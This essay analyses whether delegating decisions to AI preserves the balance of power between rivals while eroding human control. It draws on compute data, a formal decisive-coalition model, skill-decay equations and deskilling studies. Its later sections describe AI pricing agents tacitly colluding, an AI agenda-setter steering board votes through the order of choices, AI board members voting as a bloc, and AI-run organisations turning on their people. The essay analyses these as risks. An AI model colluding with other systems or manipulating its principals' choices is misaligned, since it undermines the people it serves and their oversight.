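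Access to computing power, or compute, is an obvious source of unequal gains. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap may widen, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

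Nobody knows how much of this gap would turn into a gap in power. The United States has about seven times China's share of that compute, which is a little under three doublings. If each doubling made an otherwise equal actor 7% more powerful, the split in power would be about 55 to 45. If each doubling added 23%, it would be about 64 to 36. The 7% and 23% figures are guesses, but even a weak link between compute and power would make the split unequal.

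Companies are unequal too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share exaggerates their advantage over other companies, because a company with no AI chips can rent them. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Ownership matters most in a shortage, when the owners can serve themselves first.

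AI adoption is harder to compare across actors. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests a large gap in paid use. But revenue doesn't measure the use of free models, and Chinese firms give many of theirs away. An organisation can also buy a lot of AI while delegating little to it.

### Equal pace

A lasting difference in growth rates can upset the balance of power more than a one-time change can. If one of two equal actors grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%, the first is about 9.6 times as powerful after 20 years and the second about 6.7 times, so the split is 59 to 41 and keeps getting more uneven. If one of them instead loses a tenth of its power once, perhaps because it retrains its staff to supervise AI, and then grows as fast as its rival, the split stays at 47 to 53. So a state that keeps people in charge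 can probably withstand a one-time loss of power, but even slightly slower growth each year could eventually make it weak relative to its rivals.

Accelerating growth threatens the balance of power even more. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) examines whether the leading country could come to produce over 99% of the world's output. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) In one of his arguments, growth after AGI speeds up as the economy gets bigger. A leader could then become dominant just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

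Suppose an actor's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that an actor of size 1 grows at 10% a year and one of size 1.2 grows at 12%. If two actors start at these sizes, the larger has 55% of their combined size at first, 60% after five years and 86% after eight. Both follow the same path, but the larger is 20 months ahead. No economy could follow this rule for long, because it soon implies infinite growth. Still, it shows that equal pace may not keep power balanced if one actor starts first.

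An actor's share of the world's AI computing power can already change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of chips grows that fast, an actor that adds none for a year would have its share fall by 60%, for example from 10% to 4%.

Buterin described employees changing jobs as one of the things that slow leaders down. A reply posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that this might stop once AI does the work, because no human employees would know the important secrets and there would be no human spies among the staff. If so, drift would weaken one of the things that keep it symmetric, because the organisations that delegate the most would also be the hardest to learn from.

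### Visibility and first strikes

Taylor recognised that copying the other side's strategy requires knowing it, and that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. She also noted that the right action depends on an actor's circumstances. A landlocked state, for example, learns little from how its rival automated a navy unless it understands the general method well enough to apply it to its own army.

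Rivals can't reliably count even each other's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If estimates of physical goods vary this much, outsiders will struggle to estimate how many decisions a ministry leaves to AI.

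Poor visibility does limited harm when gains don't compound. Suppose, as in the stepwise version of the two-actor game, that each tenth of oversight an actor gives up adds 0.05 to its power, and that B is always two tenths behind A. When A has given up all its oversight, it has a power of 1.5 against B's 1.4, or just under 52% of the total, and B can still catch up. Bad information can also lead B to overestimate A's lead. B may then delegate too much, and A may react in turn. Power stays fairly even, but oversight falls faster.

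A 52–48 split is harmless unless the leader can use it to win outright. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and can threaten retaliation only if at least 20 survive an attack. If its rival could destroy 70% of them, 30 would survive and the deterrent would hold. If autonomous AI helped the rival find and destroy 90%, only 10 would survive. The rival's overall power might hardly have changed, yet it could now impose its will. If both states had that ability, each would have a reason to strike first, and they would be close to the coin toss that Taylor's theorem allows.

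### Rivals that rely on the same models

The surest way for rivals to delegate at the same pace, with similar gains, is to buy the same AI, which already happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can reach all of them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that a British parliamentary committee heard evidence that the country's financial firms rely too heavily on a few providers. Each firm may have chosen sensibly, since none can tell from its own position how many others made the same choice.

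A failure that hits everyone equally leaves the balance of power as it was. But a failure can upset a balance that depends on an alliance between actors with the same weakness. Suppose A, B and C start with equal power, A and B use the same model while C uses another, and A and B rely on each other to keep C in check. If the shared model fails and A and B each lose 60% of their power, C has 56% of the remaining power, more than A and B combined.

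If A and B had separate models that each failed in one year out of ten, both would fail in the same year only once a century. If they shared a model, both would fail once a decade. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point with mathematical models that use illustrative numbers. Faults tend to average out across a large group of AI agents when the agents use separate models, but not when they share one.

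Backups make it less likely that A and B fail at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider, so one provider's failure wouldn't take down everything that depends on it. If the shared model fails once a decade and each backup has an independent 20% chance of failing too, A and B are both out of action once in 250 years. If a common flaw makes the backups fail together, that rises to once in 50 years.

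So it matters whether models from different companies fail differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This works against diversity, because rivals all want the most accurate models.

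Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This probably overstates how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. Spiro also found no clear sign that the models had influenced people on a forecasting website, but the test was too weak to rule it out.

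*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more general doubt, because whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions one includes. Unrelated systems will make the same mistake on a question with one very plausible wrong answer. For the balance of power, though, why rivals make the same mistake matters less than that they make it at the same time.

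Dependence on one provider creates a different danger. A provider that could withdraw or alter the AI that runs A, B and C might impose its will on all three, even if they were equal to one another. Comparing only A, B and C would miss this imbalance. Backups address the danger only if the actors can switch to them.

### AI systems that cooperate across organisations

Rivals' AI systems might also work together, and the best evidence so far comes from experiments on pricing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. The agents did not know the demand for their products and had to learn from their sales and profits. Two agents aiming for long-run profit ended up charging about 22% more than the competitive price, while agents aiming only for immediate profit charged that price.

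Differences between the agents mostly brought prices closer to the competitive level. Prices were 10% above that level when only one agent cared about the long run, and 7% above it when one had less access to data on its competitor's prices. They were 36% above it with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed.

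It may be wrong to call this cooperation. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents can arrive at high prices because of how they learn or decide, even if none of them punishes a rival for undercutting the others. Prices also move together when each firm chooses its most profitable response to the other. Customers pay more either way, but an arrangement that nobody enforces might break down more easily when circumstances change.

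If all the sellers charge more, their customers lose, but the sellers' relative power may not change. A balance of power is more at risk when some actors' AI systems cooperate and others are left out. If A, B and C are equally powerful and A and B coordinate, they form a bloc with two thirds of the power and C has one third, much as in Taylor's number game. C might not notice, since A and B would still look like separate organisations with separate interests.

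Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that such a bloc is most likely among actors with similar aims and information. Symmetric drift makes actors more similar in some of these ways, especially if they buy the same tools and give them the same goals. But the pricing agents were all serving their own sellers, and their restraint was profitable for both sides. The experiment doesn't show AI systems siding with one another against the organisations that use them. It also involved a handful of simulated shops, and five were already too many for the restraint to hold.

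### How fragile the balance is

The claim that no actor gains an edge if all drift together is almost certainly false if taken literally. It would be true only if everyone faced the same gains, timing and risks, and the leading states and companies start from very unequal positions. But a balance of power can survive inequality, and a 57–43 split of power may fall far short of domination.

This weaker claim can hold for decades if gains don't compound much. Suppose three rivals start out equal, and one grows by 12% a year while the other two grow by 10%. The faster one takes about 38 years to become stronger than the other two combined, which gives them plenty of time to copy whatever it does better. If it grows by 20% a year, it takes only about eight years. If growth accelerates, or if a small lead is enough for a disarming first strike, the balance could end much sooner, even though all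 three loosened oversight at the same pace.

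## How people lose control while their organisations stay evenly matched

People influence an organisation from inside when they take part in its decisions, and from outside when it needs them as workers, taxpayers, customers or soldiers. AI can weaken both kinds of influence over all rival organisations at once without changing which of them is stronger.

### Why institutions serve people at all

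The gradual disempowerment thesis is mostly about people's influence on institutions from outside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly because these institutions run on human work and thought. A state that ruins its people has nobody left to tax, and a company that nobody will work for has to close. This second influence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

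Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output, so companies mostly sell to people who earned their money by working. If AI takes over most of that work, wages will shrink as a share of income, and unless governments redistribute a great deal, people's share of spending will shrink too. Companies would then increasingly produce for other automated companies, much as in Critch's production web.

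People can lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human control in one institution to spread to others. For example, a company that grows rich by automating can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let it automate more.

### One state, step by step

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and purchases. If a quarter of its people emigrate or stop working in protest, it loses $20 billion, a fifth of its revenue. Some years later, AI does most of the work and the government raises $150 billion, only $15 billion of it from those taxes. The same protest now costs it less than $4 billion, or 2.5% of its revenue. The government is richer than before but has much less reason to give in to the protesters.

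Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed them to pay taxes and serve in armies. They also point to "rentier states", which rely largely on income from sources such as oil. Where people pay little tax, they tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

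The police and the army are another source of influence, because their members can refuse orders. If breaking up a peaceful protest takes 5,000 officers and 2,000 of them won't do it, the government probably has to negotiate. If AI surveillance and drones reduce the number needed to 50 operators, the government can choose 50 people it trusts. It may also be able to predict and prevent the protest.

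Legislators may ask AI which bills to pass, how to word them and what existing law requires. Systems that apply rules consistently and very fast replace officials who used some discretion. Citizens who want to challenge a decision may need an AI system to explain it. Legislators still vote on every bill, and citizens still elect the legislators.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the state even though crime may fall, public services may improve and people may become richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI could make up for lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

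If two rival states automate their armies at the same pace, the balance of power between them may survive, but both governments will need their citizens less. Military rivalry once gave rulers a reason to keep their people educated, healthy and willing to fight. When armies are autonomous, rulers may have more reason to spend that money on machines.

The uncertain part of the argument is its claim that votes lose their force once people's work and taxes no longer matter. Norway gets a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners don't serve in the army and often pay little tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners may be safe only because they live among workers, officials and soldiers whom the state does need. History can't settle this, because every state so far has needed more than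 a small fraction of its people. The thesis rests on a plausible mechanism and some analogies, not yet on measurements of how far the process has gone.

### Counting who can settle a decision

Influence from inside an organisation is easier to count. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

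Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence. An organisation can remove people from its decisions, include AI systems in them, or let AI shape the options people choose from. Moon and Boudreaux also propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a five-person company board decides by majority. Any three members can pass a motion, and there are ten ways to choose three of the five, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions. Now suppose AI systems replace some of the members.

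| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold 80% of the seats. With two AI members, the three people can outvote both only if they all agree. With three, the AI members can pass any motion on their own, and people need at least one AI vote to pass anything.

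The same counts show how hard it would be to undo the change. Suppose someone proposes removing the AI members. If there is one, any three of the four people can pass the motion. If there are two, a single human dissenter can defeat it. If there are three, it needs an AI member's vote, unless shareholders or a court can overrule the board.

Removing people without replacing them affects a different metric. If two of the five board members leave and their seats stay empty, any two of the remaining three can settle a matter. Minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two, and their number falls from ten to three, but all of them still consist of people.

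The counts leave out, among other things, the possibility that AI members may vote together. Suppose two of them run on the same model and always agree, while each of the three people votes at random. The pair loses only when all three people oppose it, so it is on the winning side 87.5% of the time. On an all-human board of five where everyone votes at random, each member is on the winning side about 69% of the time. Shared models, which help to keep rival organisations evenly matched, could therefore concentrate influence within each one.

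It is also hard to decide who counts as an AI member. Few boards give AI a formal vote, but a director who always votes as her AI adviser recommends has in effect given it her seat, even though the register of directors still lists her. Applying these metrics to a real organisation would therefore require finding out how people reach their decisions, which is much harder than reading the register.

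Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A company whose founder holds 51% of the votes already meets this formal condition, as does a board that can act only unanimously, but humans still control both. The condition therefore has to be read alongside the metric for who belongs to the coalition. The board with three AI members still has ten minimal coalitions, so it is formally some way from the terminal state, even though its human members already can't pass anything by themselves.

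### Deciding what reaches the vote

The third route needs no AI members. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls control of the agenda "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

Suppose the five people on the original board have to decide whether to automate their warehouses fully, halfway or not at all. Two members prefer full automation, then half, then none. Two prefer half, then none, then full. The fifth prefers none, then full, then half, because she thinks stopping halfway combines the disadvantages of the other two options.

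In a vote between full and half automation, full wins 3–2. Half beats none 4–1. But none beats full 3–2, so there is no option that beats both of the others, and the result depends on the order of the votes. An AI system that prepares the meetings can get any result it favours:

- If the board first chooses between half and none, half wins and then loses to full.
- If it first chooses between full and half, full wins and then loses to none.
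- If it first chooses between none and full, none wins and then loses to half.

All five members vote for what they want every time, and nobody deceives them. The board still has ten minimal decisive coalitions, each made up only of humans, whichever order the AI picks. All three counts would stay the same.

The economists Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied this power in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (2002). In the procedure they examined, members take turns making proposals and the group votes on each one immediately, with each successful proposal replacing the one before. They found that for some common kinds of policy, and under a variety of conditions, whoever proposes last is "effectively a dictator", even though the others keep their votes.

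Leaving out an option can be even simpler than ordering the votes. All five directors might gladly pay to keep a small team that can run the warehouses by hand, but if the AI's briefing never mentions such a team, they may not think of it. A director could guard against this by writing down her own options before reading the briefing. Boudreaux does something similar in his own work because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the AI gives him.

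There is a little evidence about how often people let AI make choices that are properly theirs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to check 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form, a potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people asked for complete scripts for messages to a partner and appeared to send them word for word, and a few later wrote that the messages hadn't really been theirs.

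That is a low rate, and these were private users rather than directors or ministers. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these cases more favourably than average. People who are pleased with an answer are unlikely to look for what the AI left out, and this is probably true of boards as well.

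### A model of how skill drains away

An organisation whose people have lost influence could in principle give it back to them. In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons this might fail. If AI systems hold the decisive votes, they would have to agree. People may no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI would be costly once it is part of many decisions.

The second reason applies well before any AI has a vote. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a stream of similar tasks, does some of them alone and delegates the rest to AI. Their two equations describe how the person's skill and reliance on AI change together:

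ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − q)(1 − s) − Δqs]

dq/dt = κq(1 − q) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here s is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and q is the share of tasks the person delegates. The AI's skill is a. The decay parameter Δ sets how fast unused skill fades, and κ sets how fast the person's delegation habits change.

In the first bracket, the gain in skill is (1 − q)(1 − s), because people learn from the tasks they do themselves and learn more when they have more left to learn. The loss is Δqs, because they forget more when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. The second bracket compares the person's error, (1 − s)², with the AI's, (1 − a)². If the person's error is larger, delegating improves results and the person delegates more. The factors in front of the brackets keep s and q between 0 and 1.

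This system has two stable outcomes. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person delegates everything and has no skill left. Which one a person reaches depends on the starting point, and a boundary curve separates the starting points that lead to each. The curve passes through a saddle point, where skill and delegation would both stay constant but from which almost any small disturbance pushes them away. The saddle lies at

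s = a and q = (1 − a) / (1 − (1 − Δ)a)

If the AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay parameter is 2, the delegation level is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

For example, two people might both start with a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. The first delegates 30% of her tasks. Her learning term is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and her forgetting term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, so her skill rises slightly. She is now better than the AI, so she delegates less, practises more and keeps improving. The second delegates 36%. His learning term is 0.32 and his forgetting term is 0.36, so his skill falls slightly. The AI is now better than he is, so he delegates more and keeps getting worse, and the two people end up at opposite extremes.

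As AI improves, the boundary moves so that more starting points lead to full delegation. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle lies at a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of one ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary never falls as a person's skill increases, so for someone with a skill of 0.5 it is at most one ninth. The woman who delegated 30% and was heading for full skill would now be on course to lose all her skill. As the AI's skill approaches 1, nearly every starting point leads to full delegation.

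Huang and Vishnoi show that someone who starts out worse than the AI can do better with it at first and still end up doing worse than they would have without it. The person can't foresee this from their results, and the better the AI, the longer the apparent gain can last.

The model isn't calibrated to data, so a third is not a safe limit for actual work. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that people learn nothing from the tasks they delegate. In a variant where they learn by studying the AI's output, they still have some skill in the bad outcome. If they learn from the output at the same rate as they forget, they end up with half the AI's skill. This variant and the others that Huang and Vishnoi tried still had two outcomes with a boundary between them.

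### From one person to an organisation

Huang and Vishnoi model individual learners, so extending their result to a ministry or a company is an inference. There are reasons to think an organisation could do better or worse than an individual.

Organisations can preserve more skill by choosing who practises. If the share of work delegated, q, stays fixed, the model gives a single long-run skill level of (1 − q)/(1 − q + Δq), where Δ is the decay parameter. Suppose a department of ten people delegates 70% of its work and Δ is 2. If everyone delegates 70% of their own tasks, each ends up with a skill of about 0.18. If three people instead do all their tasks themselves while the other seven delegate everything, the three keep full skill. The department delegates as much as before but still has people who could check the AI or take over from it. This would take some discipline, since the three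 would look slow next to their colleagues.

Organisations can lose skills faster than their members do, because people leave. If a tenth of the skilled staff leave each year and their replacements only ever work with AI, fewer than half of those who could do the job unaided remain after seven years, and about an eighth after twenty, even if none of them forgets anything. The loss would not appear in personnel records, because everyone who left was replaced.

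Shared knowledge may also have a tipping point. MIT has published an account of a model in which accurate AI gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. Because their learning also maintains a common stock of knowledge, that stock shrinks too. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the damage to common knowledge outweighs the private benefit. A group that shares knowledge is closer to an organisation than a lone learner is, but the model is still theoretical.

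### What happens to doctors who use AI

The most discussed field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues examined how well the doctors did without it in a 2025 study. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* for the American College of Gastroenterology.

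The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors performed all of these without AI, though in the second period they were using it on some of their other patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of procedures before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

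This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent on each inspection, and that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to a procedure without AI. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not quite statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas didn't change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

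The two groups of patients also differed, but the rise in the share of men, from 38% to 45%, makes the fall in the detection rate more surprising. Men had about 80% higher odds than women of having an adenoma detected, so that rise alone should have increased the rate a little.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences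 between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was not significantly different from their initial rate.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, an organisation might recover its skills soon after switching off the AI. But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its uncertainty range is roughly compatible with a fall to 23% or a rise to 31%. AI had also made no measurable difference to them while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

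Training with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. The study included only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

### What happens to people who are still learning

Controlled experiments can more easily separate cause from coincidence, but most of them test whether people acquire a skill rather than whether they lose one they have. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the second, people solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes, and a random half had an AI assistant that already had the answers. After the assistant was removed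 without warning, that half solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% in the group that had worked alone.

The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%. But the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't solve a few basic problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by asking it for the answers. The second experiment is the better guide because it tested everyone before the AI was available.

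How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or explanations, which was about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that this caused the difference, though the groups had done about equally well beforehand. People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so those who asked for answers more likely did worse because they missed the practice that the others got and were less willing to make an effort afterwards. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so people with more at stake might have tried harder.

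Results were similar for the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Here too, the people who asked for help may have been slower to begin with.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a wider set of studies, whose results are mixed. In a trial with about a thousand school students, access to a standard chatbot improved results on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints improved practice results even more and caused no detectable harm in the exam. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without. But in another trial with 211 participants, AI access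 raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim that AI raises or lowers skill across whole populations, because the experiments are small and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it.

The evidence that careless use of AI keeps newcomers from learning is stronger than the evidence that it destroys experts' skills. If newcomers don't learn, an organisation may lose its expertise through normal staff turnover alone. This would happen slowly, and a company could prevent much of it by having trainees use AI for hints and explanations, if it were willing to wait longer for their work.

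Not every lost skill matters for control. Sharma and colleagues don't regard someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Similarly, a supermarket buyer can forget how to fill in an order form and still oversee the system that places orders, as long as she can tell a sensible order from a ruinous one.

### Taking control back while rivals don't

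An organisation that wants its people back in charge has to pay to retrain them and accept slower work, while its rivals do neither. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

The two-actor game from earlier shows how much worse this is than keeping oversight throughout. In that game, dropping oversight raised an actor's power from 1 to 1.5, but an actor that valued control at more than 10 points did better by keeping it. Suppose A values control at 12 points a year but has gradually lost it anyway, through habit or because it noticed too late, and so has B. Each has half the power, so A's payoff is 50 − 12 = 38 points a year.

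If A could restore oversight overnight, its share of power would fall to 40% and its payoff would rise to 40, a small improvement. But its people are out of practice. If rebuilding takes three years, during which A's power is only 0.8 and its people aren't yet really in control, A has 35% of the combined power and a payoff of about 23 a year, roughly 15 less than if it had done nothing. After that it gains 2 points a year, so it needs another 23 years to make up the loss. So an actor that would have been right to keep its oversight could reasonably decide not to restore it.

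A might not get those 23 years. While A rebuilds, B has 65% of their combined power, which may be enough to impose its will. Drift had left the two evenly matched, and A would upset that balance by putting people back in charge. If B rebuilds at the same time and speed, each keeps half the power throughout. Assuming B values control as much as A does, their payoffs stay at 38 for the three years and then rise to 50.

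## Whether drift ends in the same place as defection

In the earlier comparison, people directed 10% of all power both after symmetric drift and after one actor had defected and taken everything. The two outcomes are the same by that measure, but it leaves out who holds the power, how many independent powers remain, and whether anyone could undo the change. The comparison also assumes that the defection succeeds, though it could fail.

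### Four points of comparison

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and people make 90% of the decisions in each. This could end in at least four ways.

| Outcome | Who holds power | How much people decide | Independent powers | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three drift | A, B and C, a third each | 10% in each | Three, or fewer if they rely on the same AI | Rebuilding lost skills, preferably in all three at once |
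| A defects and wins | A | 10%, all of it by people in A | One | The consent of whoever or whatever runs A |
| A defects and the others stop it | Mostly B and C | About 90% | Two or three | Repairing the damage |
| A defects and the others copy it | A, B and C, roughly a third each | 10% in each | Three | Calling back people who left recently, preferably in all three at once |

If B and C copy A, the three end up almost exactly where drift would have taken them, only sooner. The faster change is easier to undo because more of the people who can do the work are still available. At the turnover assumed earlier, a tenth of staff a year, 81% remain two years after a sudden switch, compared with about 12% after twenty years of drift. If A wins outright, the skills also last for a while, but A can stop anyone from using them.

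A fair comparison has to count attempts that fail. Suppose an attempted defection has a 30% chance of winning, a 50% chance of being stopped and a 20% chance of being copied. If people direct 90% of power when it is stopped and 10% otherwise, they direct 50% on average. If half of all drifts stalled with people still directing 60%, and the rest left them with 10%, the average would be 35%. With these invented numbers, an open attempt leaves people with more control on average, because the other actors have a good chance of stopping it. But the averages ignore the damage done in stopping the defector, and after a war there might be much less power for people to direct.

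Having three AI-run organisations instead of one makes it less likely that people have nowhere to go, but more likely that at least one organisation turns against the people who live under it. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of turning. With one organisation, the chance that people have nowhere to go is 10%. With three, the chance that all of them turn is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is 27%. The second figure matters more if one hostile organisation can hurt everyone, for instance with an engineered disease. If all three run on the same model, they may turn together, which would raise the chance of having nowhere to go from 0.1% to near 10%.

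The share of decisions that people make is the hardest of the four points to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power that matters, because they may be getting exactly the programs they want. So whether the 90% of decisions that AI makes are a loss to people depends on alignment, which is how well the AI does what the people it serves want.

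### Why an aligned company would abandon its owners

In the discussion below the production web story, Paul Christiano asked Critch what the companies in the story were doing for their shareholders. A company with perfectly aligned AI would also automate everything, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition explains why a company would produce and invest a lot, but not why the proceeds would stop going to its owners.

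Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. An AI system that served its owners would put as much effort into securing their food, water and oxygen as into building factories, and would have good reason to warn them early.

A possible answer is that companies that spend anything on people lose to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too slow to matter. Suppose the average saving rate is 99% and one group saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only a bit under a third. A group that began with 30% of the world's wealth would then have about 21% of a far larger total.

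Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost nothing. Whether this arithmetic applies depends on how errors combine. If an AI system makes a million separate decisions and each wastes 0.01% of what is at stake in it, the total waste is 0.01%. Errors multiply when each step builds on the one before, as when an AI system designs its successor, which designs the next. After 100 such generations, 99% of the original alignment would remain, and after 10,000, only 37%. Critch's worry is therefore serious for long chains of unsupervised redesign but weak for ordinary business.

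He also argued that competition lowers the degree of alignment over time, as when a board cancels its check-ins with an automated chief executive to keep up with other companies. Christiano called that executive simply misaligned, because a system that serves its owners well only under constant checking has the fault that alignment research is meant to remove. Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. By that measure, a system is only slightly misaligned if a small team can correct it in a couple of days, and badly misaligned if correcting it takes as much effort as training it did.

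This is partly a dispute about a word. But Christiano shows that competition to produce isn't enough for automated companies to ruin their owners, and that the AI must also fail to serve them. Critch shows that nobody can take good alignment for granted in a race, because owners may choose to have less of it. If Critch is right, Christiano's objection identifies what goes wrong under drift but doesn't make it less likely.

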